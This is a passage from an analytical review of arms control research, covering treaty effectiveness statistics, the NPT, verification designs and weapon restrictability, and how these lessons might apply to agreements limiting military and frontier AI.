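The statistical method may also favour trade treaties. To compare outcomes as different as tariffs and torture, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. If one study estimates that a treaty raised trade by 5 percent, with a standard error of 1 point, its Z-statistic is 5. If another estimates that a treaty cut the number of wars by 40 percent, with a standard error of 30 points, its Z-statistic is only 1.3. That is too low to be statistically significant, though the second treaty would matter far more if the estimate were right. Researchers have trade figures for almost every pair of countries in every year, whereas wars and secret weapons programmes are rare. Security treaties could therefore do badly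 in this comparison even if they worked.

Two further results bear on how governments should negotiate. Treaties from smaller forums tended to have larger effects, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than five countries as the more successful kind. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that consensus talks among many states weaken a text, which fits the complaints about the consensus rule. But small groups also tend to consist of governments that already agree, which could also explain the larger effects. Studies also found larger effects when they measured them right after signing than at ratification or entry into force. The team infers that negotiating and signing may change governments more than the legal obligation does. But governments may equally sign when they have just changed course for other reasons, and then some of the effect measured soon after signing would have come before the treaty.

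Hoffman and colleagues were at least right to measure effect instead of compliance. Compliance can be high because states promised little, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* adds the opposite case, in which states often break a rule but still change their behavior because of it. If a treaty required two rivals to cut their missiles from 1,000 each to 100, and both stopped at 200, both would be in violation even though they had eliminated four-fifths of their missiles.

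### Would members have behaved the same way anyway?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has done very well by the simplest measures, though a treaty with no effect could have the same record. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, notes that more than 190 countries have signed it and only North Korea has withdrawn. No country has managed to build nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections.

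Suppose 100 states consider a treaty against nuclear weapons that changes nothing about what any of them does. The 80 states with no interest in the bomb all join. Of the 20 that want it, four join to get help with civilian reactors and 16 stay out. Two of those four then start a weapons programme, as do eight of the 16. That is about 2 percent of the 84 members and 50 percent of the 16 non-members. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the treaty prevented almost all proliferation.

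This is called the selection problem, because states tend to join the treaties they would have kept anyway. One remedy is matching, which means comparing members only with similar outsiders. Knowing which 20 states wanted the bomb would let the researcher in the example compare the four members among them with the 16 outsiders. Half of each group started a programme, so the treaty would correctly appear to have had no effect.

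Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu applied this remedy to the NPT in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Of 13 earlier quantitative studies they listed, six found less proliferation among members, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Fuhrmann and Lupu used each country's measurable characteristics to estimate how likely it was to have ratified in each year, then matched members with similar non-members. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, nearly six times a member's 1.14 percent chance.

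CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that any statistical method can settle the question. Matching can account only for what researchers observe, and a government that wants the bomb has good reason to hide its intentions. Some members never wanted nuclear weapons. Others did, but joined reluctantly under pressure from allies or for access to civilian technology. In a third group, a later government regretted that its country had joined but feared that expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. The treaty restrains the second and third groups, but all three look the same in the data. The econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call such problems "fundamentally unidentified questions".

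The data also have more ordinary weaknesses. Few states have built nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when several secret programmes began and ended, so recoding a handful of cases can change a result. In defence of their estimate, Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse it, but a secret wish for nuclear weapons could be that strong.

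Scholars of international money had a similar dispute over a promise that members of the International Monetary Fund make not to restrict certain foreign payments. Beth Simmons estimated in 2000 that the promise restrained governments. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of the apparent effect came from which governments had chosen to make it. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Daniel Hopkins argued that most of the gap between the two estimates came from the choice of statistical model and little from selection. When they matched the data first, they got an effect close to Simmons's original figure. Selection therefore does not always distort estimates as much as it could. This result may not carry over to nuclear treaties, however, because a government's secret wish for a bomb is not on public record the way its payment restrictions are.

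Fuhrmann and Lupu's comparison could also understate the NPT's effect. One argument for the treaty is that it makes each state less uncertain about what its neighbours are doing. If so, it also reassures states that never joined, since they have less to fear from neighbours that did. A comparison between members and non-members cannot detect a benefit that both receive. The NPT probably did reduce the spread of nuclear weapons, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

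### What arms control agreements contain

Researchers can at least observe what governments wrote into their agreements. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*, a project at Uppsala University in Sweden, includes a database of 128 arms control agreements. In April 2026 the centre ran a two-day online "research sprint" in which more than 20 teams of professionals, early-career researchers and students searched the data for lessons for AI governance. Several teams published short posts. Two days is enough to count and sort agreements but leaves little time to test explanations, so the counts are more trustworthy than the reasons the teams gave for them.

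*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts the agreements, which date from 1817 to 2021, into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body with rights of access checks what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. The lowest level has no oversight and is the largest group, with nearly 40 percent of the agreements.

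Wan and colleagues consider such agreements fragile. Some surely are, but Coe and Vaynman's model allows for agreements that need no inspection clause because states can learn enough from spies and satellites. The count also weights every agreement equally, regardless of how many states or weapons it covers.

The second finding is that governments concluded 17 agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two was New START, which expired in February 2026 without a successor. That left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a formal system of monitoring for the first time in decades. The INF Treaty had already ended in 2019.

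The category of "verified" agreements is broader than its definition. Wan and colleagues include SALT and the INF Treaty, although the superpowers monitored each other and no independent body checked either agreement. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and observed every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari give this example in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, which covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties carried out the inspections themselves 95 percent of the time. In treaties with more members, an international institution supplied the inspectors 47 percent of the time.

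The difference makes practical sense because two governments can arrange to inspect each other, but a hundred would need thousands of separate arrangements. An accusation from a neutral inspector is also harder to dismiss as political. Institutions used cameras, seals and other remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. But all ten clauses that forbid interference with a rival's satellites and similar equipment were in two-party treaties, as were all seven bans on hiding things from that equipment. Few states could collect intelligence this way, so a promise not to obstruct it would have been of little use to most members of a large treaty.

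A third team wanted to know whether governments build stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. Miars, Riley and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements on six features:

- the number of inspection mechanisms
- how much access inspectors get
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections happen automatically or only on request
- provisions on satellites and other national means of surveillance
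- how many phases the verification covers

Their online tool lets users change the weight of each feature and see how the ranking changes. Suppose that under one treaty two rivals inspect each other's bases on a fixed schedule, while under another independent inspectors visit only when a member asks. The first treaty ranks higher if users give more weight to scheduled inspections than to independent inspectors. A ranking of treaties by strength of verification therefore depends partly on a judgement about which features matter, and a claim that nuclear treaties have the strongest verification should hold under several sets of weights before anyone relies on it.

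### Trust, doubt and the form of an agreement

Wan and colleagues attribute the burst of verified agreements in the 1990s to mutual trust at a time when both sides felt highly vulnerable, and they think this opportunity has closed. Vaynman argues almost the opposite in *Enemies in Agreement* (February 2026). In her view, rivals reach agreements when they become less sure of each other, usually because of political upheaval in one of the countries, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest.

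Vaynman's dataset contains about 225 agreements since 1713, which makes arms control only somewhat more frequent than war between states. The total is much higher than Uppsala's 128 partly because her data start a century earlier. Her definition is also broad, covering any written agreement in which states restrain their military forces, including terms that a victor imposes, as in the Treaty of Versailles.

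Her argument depends on what one government believes about another. In an example with invented numbers, a government gains 5 units from an agreement if its rival is honest. If the rival cheats, the government loses 6 units with no monitoring, 3 if the two sides exchange reports and 1 if inspectors visit. Exchanging reports itself takes away 0.4 units, and inspections take away 1. Without any agreement, formal or informal, the government gets zero.

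| Chance that the rival would cheat | No monitoring | Exchange of reports | Inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 | Informal understanding |
| 20% | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | Agreement with reports |
| 60% | −1.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | Agreement with inspections |
| 90% | −4.9 | −2.6 | −1.4 | No agreement |

A government does not seek a formal agreement with a rival if it trusts the rival enough not to need one, or if it is nearly certain the rival would cheat. Upheaval in the rival country makes either kind of government less sure of its judgement. The trusting government moves from the first row to the second and asks for a formal agreement with light monitoring, which Vaynman calls *hedging*. The suspicious government moves from the last row to the third and takes a chance on a deal with intrusive inspections, which she calls *risking*. Neither government needs to know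 whether the change in the other country is for the better.

The INF Treaty is the opening example of risking in Vaynman (2026), according to which doubts on both sides probably made the treaty possible. In late 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers wrote memos about Ronald Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the midterm elections. On 10 September 1987, in Miami, Reagan's advisers argued in front of him about how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. The two governments signed the treaty that December, and it led to the inspections at Votkinsk.

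Her account fits the INF talks better than an explanation based on trust alone, because governments that trusted each other would have had little reason to station inspectors at each other's factories for thirteen years. It also adds to her earlier work with Coe, which explained the same treaty mainly by a safer method of inspection. The 17 verified agreements of the 1990s are compatible with her account, since the collapse of the Soviet Union would count as a very large upheaval. But they do not show whether trust or upheaval better explains the agreements, because both rose in those years.

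A single case is also weak support for a theory about political change, because almost any treaty between the superpowers came soon after an American election, a Soviet succession or a cabinet reshuffle. A useful test would compare how often rivals reached agreements in turbulent years and in quiet ones. If Vaynman is right, the years since 2022 should have offered more opportunities for arms control than the poor relations between governments suggest. So far, governments have let New START expire without taking any.

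### Signing without ratifying

*Signed but Not Sealed*, another of the sprint's posts, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, finds that the ratification gap is concentrated in a handful of agreements. In the Uppsala data, 33 signatories of the Arms Trade Treaty had not ratified it, a gap of 25 percent. The gap was 28 percent for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and 27 percent for the Outer Space Treaty. The Iran nuclear deal has a gap of 100 percent because its negotiators wanted to avoid a vote in the US Senate and so made it a political commitment.

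The share of signatories that have not ratified is lower in newer United Nations figures, which the post gives in a closing note. For the Arms Trade Treaty, 25 signatories have yet to ratify. The note gives 143 signatories, but the older figures imply only about 130, so the larger number probably includes states that acceded without signing. Out of 130, the share is about 19 percent. For the nuclear prohibition treaty, 21 of 95 signatories have yet to ratify, or 22 percent. The share often falls over time as parliaments approve treaties, although the Outer Space Treaty has been open since 1967 and still has one of the highest.

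The team tested whether three features of an agreement's design predict its gap: the number of verification mechanisms, whether it had procedures for compliance and disputes, and whether it had two parties or more than two. None had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. Agreements with more verification mechanisms had slightly smaller gaps, and the team suggests that credible checks may give governments confidence instead of deterring them.

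A less encouraging explanation is that the ratification gap includes only states that signed. Suppose 100 states sign a treaty with no inspections and 75 ratify it, a gap of 25 percent. Another treaty has strict inspections, and because of them only 40 states sign, of which 38 ratify. Its gap is only 5 percent, but it has about half as many members. The test therefore cannot rule out that strict verification reduces participation. To do that, researchers would need to count the states that could have signed but did not.

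Andersson Sundén and colleagues think domestic politics explains the gap, but they base this on earlier research and individual cases and did not test it with the database. The American cases are persuasive. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and in 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which cannot enter into force without the United States. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty but never ratified it, and in April 2019 President Trump announced at a meeting of the National Rifle Association that the country would withdraw its signature. The team attributes delay in China more to strategic calculation and to bargaining among the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. In any country, a long delay also increases the risk that a new government will not want what its predecessor signed.

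### Why enforcement could matter when design does not predict ratification

Hoffman and colleagues associate enforcement with better results, while the Uppsala team finds that a treaty's design is a poor predictor of whether signatories ratify it. The two findings concern different measures of success. Suppose 100 states sign each of two treaties and 80 ratify each one, because the same parliaments object to both, but only the first treaty penalises violations. If 5 percent of members cheat under the first and 30 percent under the second, enforcement has made the treaty much more effective without narrowing the gap between signatures and ratifications.

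The studies also tested different features. The Uppsala team examined verification, compliance and dispute procedures, but did not test penalties separately. Like the Uppsala team, Hoffman and colleagues found that the nearest equivalents in their study, oversight, complaint and transparency mechanisms, made no measurable difference to a treaty's effect. Penalties were the exception. Verification can still be useful in arms control, because a government can hardly punish a violation it has not detected, but an inspection report changes little if no one will act on it.

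Penalties may still keep states out. A government that expects to break a promise, or fears that a successor might, has good reason not to sign a treaty that would punish it. The ratification gap does not count states that never sign. Selection could also explain part of the enforcement result. Governments accept penalties most readily for promises they already intend to keep, and a treaty made up of such promises would show good results even if nobody ever imposed a penalty.

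## Comparing technologies: which weapons have been successfully restricted

Governments have kept the ban on lasers designed to blind people, but they broke the ban on bombing undefended cities. Both bans were legally binding and neither came with inspectors, so the different outcomes may have more to do with the weapons than with the treaties. Several scholars have compared weapons to find out which kinds governments can restrict.

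### What makes a weapon easier to give up

In a CNAS study, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth judge arms control by whether states held back. They explain success by how much states wanted a restriction (desirability) and how workable it was (feasibility).

Whether states want to restrict a weapon depends on its military value and on how horrible people find it. Poison gas has some military value because even the threat of it makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which narrow their view and spoil their aim. Most armies have given it up because this advantage does not outweigh the suffering it causes and the risk that the enemy will retaliate with gas. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, but the states that have them keep them because no other weapon gives the same advantage. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that military value matters most.

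People's horror at particular weapons is not always logical. Scharre and Lamberth see no obvious reason why blinding an enemy with a laser is worse than killing him. Custom also matters, and ancient rules against poison probably made it easier to ban chemical weapons. Fear of how the enemy will react can also lead a country to give up a weapon. In the First World War, German soldiers carried a bayonet with saw teeth for cutting wood. Reports spread that British and French troops were torturing and killing men they caught with one, and Germany withdrew the bayonet without any agreement.

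An agreement is more feasible if it draws a clear line, states can check on one another, and only a few of them need to take part. Armed forces must also be able to obey it in practice, which was the main difficulty in restricting submarines and bombers.

### Submarines and bombers

Maritime law required a submarine to surface, give a warning and take a merchant ship's crew on board before sinking the ship. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable to even a lightly armed merchant ship. Governments still wrote rules for submarine warfare into the London agreements of 1930 and 1936, but compliance collapsed once they were at war again.

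The 1899 Hague conference banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. Governments renewed the ban in 1907. According to *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015), France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the new version, which is technically still in force but never significantly restrained bombing.

Lamberth and Scharre explain that the delegates who agreed the separate 1907 rule protecting undefended cities did not foresee how little a city could do against bombers. A city with anti-aircraft guns could count as defended and lose the rule's protection, even though the guns did little to keep bombers away.

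Britain and Germany both began the Second World War by bombing only military targets. In August 1940, German crews flew off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then launched the Blitz. Lamberth and Scharre conclude from this that a rule is hard to keep if forces can break it by accident. They also cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

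### Thirty-seven attempts since 1868

CNAS's study includes a table with a verdict on each attempt at arms control, from ancient Indian rules on poisoned arrows to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. Thirty-seven of the entries date from 1868 or later.

| Verdict | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 14 | Expanding bullets, blinding lasers, weapons in Antarctica |
| Successful with exceptions | 8 | Spread of nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, landmines (1997) |
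| Mixed or partial success | 4 | Incendiary weapons, missile exports |
| Overtaken by technology, but respected in spirit | 1 | Exploding bullets |
| Short-lived or collapsed | 5 | Size of navies, missile defences, intermediate-range missiles |
| Failed | 5 | Gas (1899), bombing of undefended cities, landmines (1980) |

States succeeded at least broadly in 22 of the 37 cases (59 percent). Ten attempts (27 percent) failed outright or did not last.

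These rates depend on which cases are in the table. It comes from Scharre's earlier work, so one scholar chose the cases and judged their outcomes. The table omits most talks that produced no text. Lamberth and Scharre name 18 years between 1868 and 1938 in which the leading military powers met to discuss arms control, and ten of those years have no entry. The table also omits the interwar attempt to limit armies and air forces, and the failed American–Soviet missile freeze of 1964. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, record three more failures, in talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, but Scharre counts the superpowers' tacit restraint over these weapons as a success. Adding these five failures would lower the success rate to 52 percent.

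Other ways of counting would raise the success rate. For example, SALT I, SALT II and three later treaties on nuclear arsenals form a single entry, and listing them separately would bring the original rate to 63 percent.

Some of the 14 successes were easy. Four concern Antarctica, the moon, the seabed and weapons of mass destruction in space. Scharre and Lamberth themselves say that bans on taking weapons to new places such as Antarctica and the moon have worked only where weapons there had little military value, so such bans may have changed very little.

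A few of the table's verdicts look generous or out of date. It describes the bans on landmines and cluster munitions as generally successful, but the main text calls the resulting restraint mixed, and the United States, Russia and China never signed the landmine treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it. The table also counts the limits on nuclear arsenals as a success, but the last of them ended when New START expired in 2026. The table's three other caps on numbers or deployments, which covered navies, missile defences and conventional forces in Europe, had already broken down by 2022.

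### Simple bans and informal deals

Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans outlast rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. In their table, the treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions forbid states to develop, produce, stockpile or use the weapon, and all four count as generally successful. Another four entries let armed forces keep a weapon but restrict how they use it. Of these, the rules on bombing, the rules on submarines and the 1980 rules on landmines failed, and those on incendiary weapons had mixed success.

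A complete ban is easier to keep than a partial one because both sides in a war can understand a rule like "no gas" without discussing it, and each can see when the other has broken it. If the rule has exceptions, a hard-pressed commander can argue that one applies. A complete ban also removes the weapon from arsenals before a war starts, when giving it up is easier.

But negotiators seem to turn to rules on use when a weapon is too valuable to ban completely. Such rules would then do badly even if the type of rule made no difference. Governments considered banning submarines completely in 1899 and again in 1921–22, but no ban took effect. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that complete bans on submarines and military aircraft might have worked, but judging by the submarine talks, governments would probably not have agreed to them.

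Some bans are also less simple than they look. The convention on cluster munitions prohibits states from ever using them, but its definition excludes weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions that meet several further conditions. Australia, for example, wanted to keep artillery shells of this kind. The American–Soviet missile treaties were openly complicated but still worked for years. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the treaties having only two parties and applying in peacetime.

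The table also fits their claim that legal status matters little. Of the 30 legally binding entries, 18 (60 percent) succeeded at least broadly. Of the six with no binding text, four succeeded and two had some success. Three of these six were tacit understandings, on saw-toothed bayonets, anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs. The other three were groups of states that restrict exports of dangerous technology.

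However, the comparison makes informal deals look more successful than they are. Historians can find the text of a failed treaty, but a tacit understanding that breaks down may leave no record, so the list includes mainly the understandings that succeeded. Export groups also require less of their members. Most let a government keep a weapon while stopping others from getting it, which the government usually wants to do anyway. Their record is therefore weak evidence of whether a government would give up one of its own weapons without a binding treaty.

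### Two other lists of criteria

Watts names six traits that affect how readily a weapon can be regulated. The most important is effectiveness, which includes the ability to reach enemies that other weapons cannot and to win a war. The other five are novelty, how widely armed forces have deployed the weapon, whether field hospitals can treat its wounds, how much it disrupts the social or military order, and notoriety.

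Crootof (2015) considers only bans and lists eight traits that make them more likely to succeed. It helps if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, cannot be aimed at soldiers alone, works badly or has a substitute. It also helps if the ban is narrow and clear, builds on earlier rules, has public support and attracts the states that matter.

Watts and Crootof both think effective weapons are hard to restrict, but they disagree about the most important case, chemical weapons. Watts holds that these never offered much military advantage, so their ban fits the rule. Crootof, responding to this kind of argument, says they had proved useful in many situations, which makes the ban an exception. Since two experts can disagree this much about a weapon's usefulness even in hindsight, effectiveness is a weaker predictor of whether a weapon can be restricted than it first appears.

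Watts and Crootof also disagree about how much unnecessary suffering matters. Watts argues that the legal principles against unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate attack and treachery remain the main guide to which restrictions will succeed. Crootof observes that campaigners have claimed nearly every weapon they wanted to ban causes unnecessary suffering, so the claim alone does little to secure a ban. Terrible injuries can still help indirectly, by stirring public opposition to a weapon.

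These lists are more useful as reminders of what to consider than as tested theories. Crootof draws eight traits from about nine kinds of weapon or warfare and does not weigh the traits against one another. Because there are almost as many traits as cases, some combination of traits will fit nearly any outcome.

Predictions are a better test. Crootof, who stresses that armed forces already use autonomous weapons, concluded that states were unlikely to ban them successfully. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also thought states were unlikely to accept a meaningful treaty in the immediate future. Ten years later there is still no treaty, so both have been right so far, but new weapons treaties are so rare that these predictions were fairly likely to come true.

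### What outsiders can see, and what inspectors would learn

Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies most worsen the trade-off between catching cheats and exposing secrets. They measure each technology's *distinguishability* and *integration*. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how firms develop it, where armed forces deploy it and how quickly they could convert a civilian version. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It tends to increase as the technology gets cheaper.

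Other states need to inspect more closely when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is also widespread, each inspection reveals more about things the agreement does not cover. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies, covering every kind of weapon and weapon platform that states have used in modern times. Some are counted more than once because they changed over the years, giving 29 episodes.

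| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | 2 episodes, such as long-range rockets after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 episodes, such as tanks. States must keep inspections limited. |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | 6 episodes, such as nuclear technology. States need close inspections but can tolerate them. | 5 episodes, such as spacecraft after 1970. The "dead zone", where agreements almost never emerge. |

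Long-range rockets moved from one group to another as military and space rockets became easier to tell apart. When the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, it already knew where the main Soviet launch facilities were. But the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, military missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on SALT I. Coe and Vaynman had credited spy satellites with this success. Vaynman and Volpe add that satellites were more useful once there was a visible difference to photograph.

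Tanks are easy to tell from civilian vehicles, but they are kept on bases with other things that armies want to hide. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe therefore allowed inspections but limited when and where they could take place. Under the Korean armistice, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

Nuclear technology has the opposite problem, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and only inspectors can tell which it is doing. But inspecting the plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but did not mention any danger to the country's other defences.

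Spacecraft have both problems. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it. In the talks of 1978–79, Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned anti-satellite weapons, and the Americans could not work out how to prove that it was harmless. By 1984, the Reagan administration considered a complete ban impossible to verify and thought inspections would reveal too much about American satellites. The timing supports Vaynman and Volpe's explanation, because the same two governments signed SALT II in June 1979 while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. Bad relations alone therefore cannot have been the obstacle.

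The other technologies in the dead zone are cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles and biotechnology since 1953. Only biotechnology has led to an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

The evidence is limited because five episodes are few, and Vaynman and Volpe judged both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. Their grid also mainly covers whether states can design an agreement, not whether they keep it. Submarines, for example, fall in the group with 16 episodes, where agreements are possible. States did reach agreements on them, but Scharre's table lists these as failures because they collapsed in war.

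### Where artificial intelligence belongs

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and both armed forces and businesses will use AI for so many purposes that inspectors could learn a great deal from examining it. They therefore expect attempts to limit military AI to fail even after its uses become clear. They suggest restricting what states do with AI instead, although governments could then respond only after the damage was done.

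This is a forecast, not one of Vaynman and Volpe's findings. Their 24 technologies are all weapons or weapon platforms, and they left out technologies such as electricity that improve weapons but aren't weapons themselves. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity for this reason. Vaynman and Volpe say that most of the technologies they left out would have fallen in the dead zone, but also that states had little to gain from restricting them. The absence of treaties on electricity is therefore weak evidence about AI, which some governments may have strong reasons to restrict.

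The answer also depends on what an agreement restricts. An agreement on the software in weapons seems to belong in the dead zone. Inspectors could examine a drone's code, but its owner could change it after they left, much faster than a country could build a new missile. Lamberth and Scharre mention devices that would report any change, but note that an innocent update on the eve of a conflict could then look like cheating. An agreement could instead ban all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles because it was hard to check which ones carried nuclear warheads.

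An agreement on training the most powerful models might be easier to check. Developers train these models on large numbers of specialised chips, and only a few countries control the key steps in making them. In October 2022, the United States was able to restrict China's supply of even those chips made in other countries, because their makers relied on American equipment. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the controls could work even if some chips got through, since a developer needs a great many to train a leading model.

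A limit on computing power would also avoid the problem of telling military from civilian AI, because it would apply to both, but states would then give up civilian benefits as well. Inspections would still carry risks, since a data centre can serve many customers and a visitor might learn more there than at a reactor. Software that proves what a program does without revealing its contents could reduce this risk, but Lamberth and Scharre present it as a future possibility.

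Some researchers want to go beyond inspections. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites two 2025 studies, by Aarne and Petrie and by Scher and Thiergart, that describe a system in which members would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure. Any member could halt development by withholding its key. This would be much stronger than the usual threats of sanctions or retaliation, but governments would first have to agree to install the system in some of their most valuable facilities.

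There are also serious objections to relying on chips. Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, so limits on chips become much less effective once someone steals or publishes the model. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023 despite the company's attempts to restrict access. Export controls also encourage other countries to build their own chip industries. And developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power.

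The largest training runs therefore look closer to nuclear technology than to cyber weapons on Vaynman and Volpe's grid. Their military purpose is hard to recognise, but they need expensive facilities that few countries have. This could change, as it did for spacecraft, if chips become cheap and widely available. A favourable position on the grid also does not make states want an agreement. Scharre and Lamberth put military value first among the factors, and many armed forces expect a great deal from AI.

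### How an agreement on AI could end

Finke asks when governments should raise or abolish a limit they have agreed on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. In the example, the members are China and the NATO countries, and none of them can switch off another's data centres.

Finke reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. These agreements mainly cover what happens if one state wants to leave early. START and New START had fixed terms, but also let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

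Finke compares seven approaches by four standards. Accuracy means that a condition would reflect a real fall in the danger, even if companies tried to manipulate it. Verifiability means that everyone could tell whether the condition had been met. The other two standards are how much freedom members keep and whether earlier treaties provide a good precedent.

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Members' freedom | Precedent |
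|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members agree on later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

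Progress on safety is the most accurate condition, but experts disagree on how to measure it. A fixed date is easy to check, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer, and companies could spend the last months before it preparing to race ahead.

Finke therefore recommends combining a fixed term with conditions for raising the limit. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. These would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

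A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so members could withdraw before the newcomer was ready. Only about 28 percent of the 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites had shorter notice periods. A longer period would leave members exposed to the newcomer, but it would give them more time to talk a departing rival out of leaving.

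The limit on computing power could also become less effective over the five-year term. Finke acknowledges that it would not stop progress, because better methods and data would continue to improve the models. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given performance in image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If the same rate applied to the most powerful models, the requirement would fall about a hundredfold in five years. A model that needed 100 times the permitted computing power at the start would fit within the limit by the end, and inspectors who counted only chips would find no violation.

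## Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons: three treaties with almost all states

Almost all states belong to the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and Scharre's table lists all three as at least broadly successful. Diplomats drafted them in the same Geneva forum, whose name changed over the years. The nuclear and chemical treaties give international inspectors wide powers, but the biological treaty has no inspectors.

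| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opened for signature** | 1968 | 1972 | 1993 |
| **Main drafters** | The United States and the Soviet Union | Britain, then the two superpowers | The whole forum, with advice from industry |
| **Time from first drafts to final text** | About 3 years | About 2 years | About 12 years |
| **What members give up** | Nuclear weapons, except for five states | All biological weapons | All chemical weapons, including existing stocks |
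| **What they gain, besides others' restraint** | Civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament | A promise of scientific exchange | Free trade in chemicals and help if attacked |
| **Checks** | Inspections | Annual reports that nobody verifies | Inspections, some at short notice |
| **Parties** | About 190 | Nearly 190 | 193 |
| **Notable outsiders** | India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | Israel, Egypt | Israel, Egypt, North Korea |

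### The nuclear bargain

Ireland campaigned at the UN from 1958 for a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union did most of the drafting. They jointly chaired an eighteen-nation committee in Geneva, and each put forward a draft in 1965. The main dispute was over a proposed nuclear-armed NATO fleet with crews from several countries, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany a share in the control of nuclear weapons. After the United States dropped the plan, the two governments could submit identical drafts in August 1967. They left the article on inspections blank because the members of Euratom, the European nuclear agency, wanted to keep their own inspections. The General Assembly endorsed the finished treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

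Under the NPT, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons, while all other members promise never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, the non-nuclear members have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and every member undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. The non-nuclear states on the committee had wanted a firmer commitment to disarm, but the treaty sets no deadline. They did get its first term limited to 25 years, which gave them some leverage over the nuclear powers. They gave up that leverage in 1995, when members extended the treaty indefinitely.

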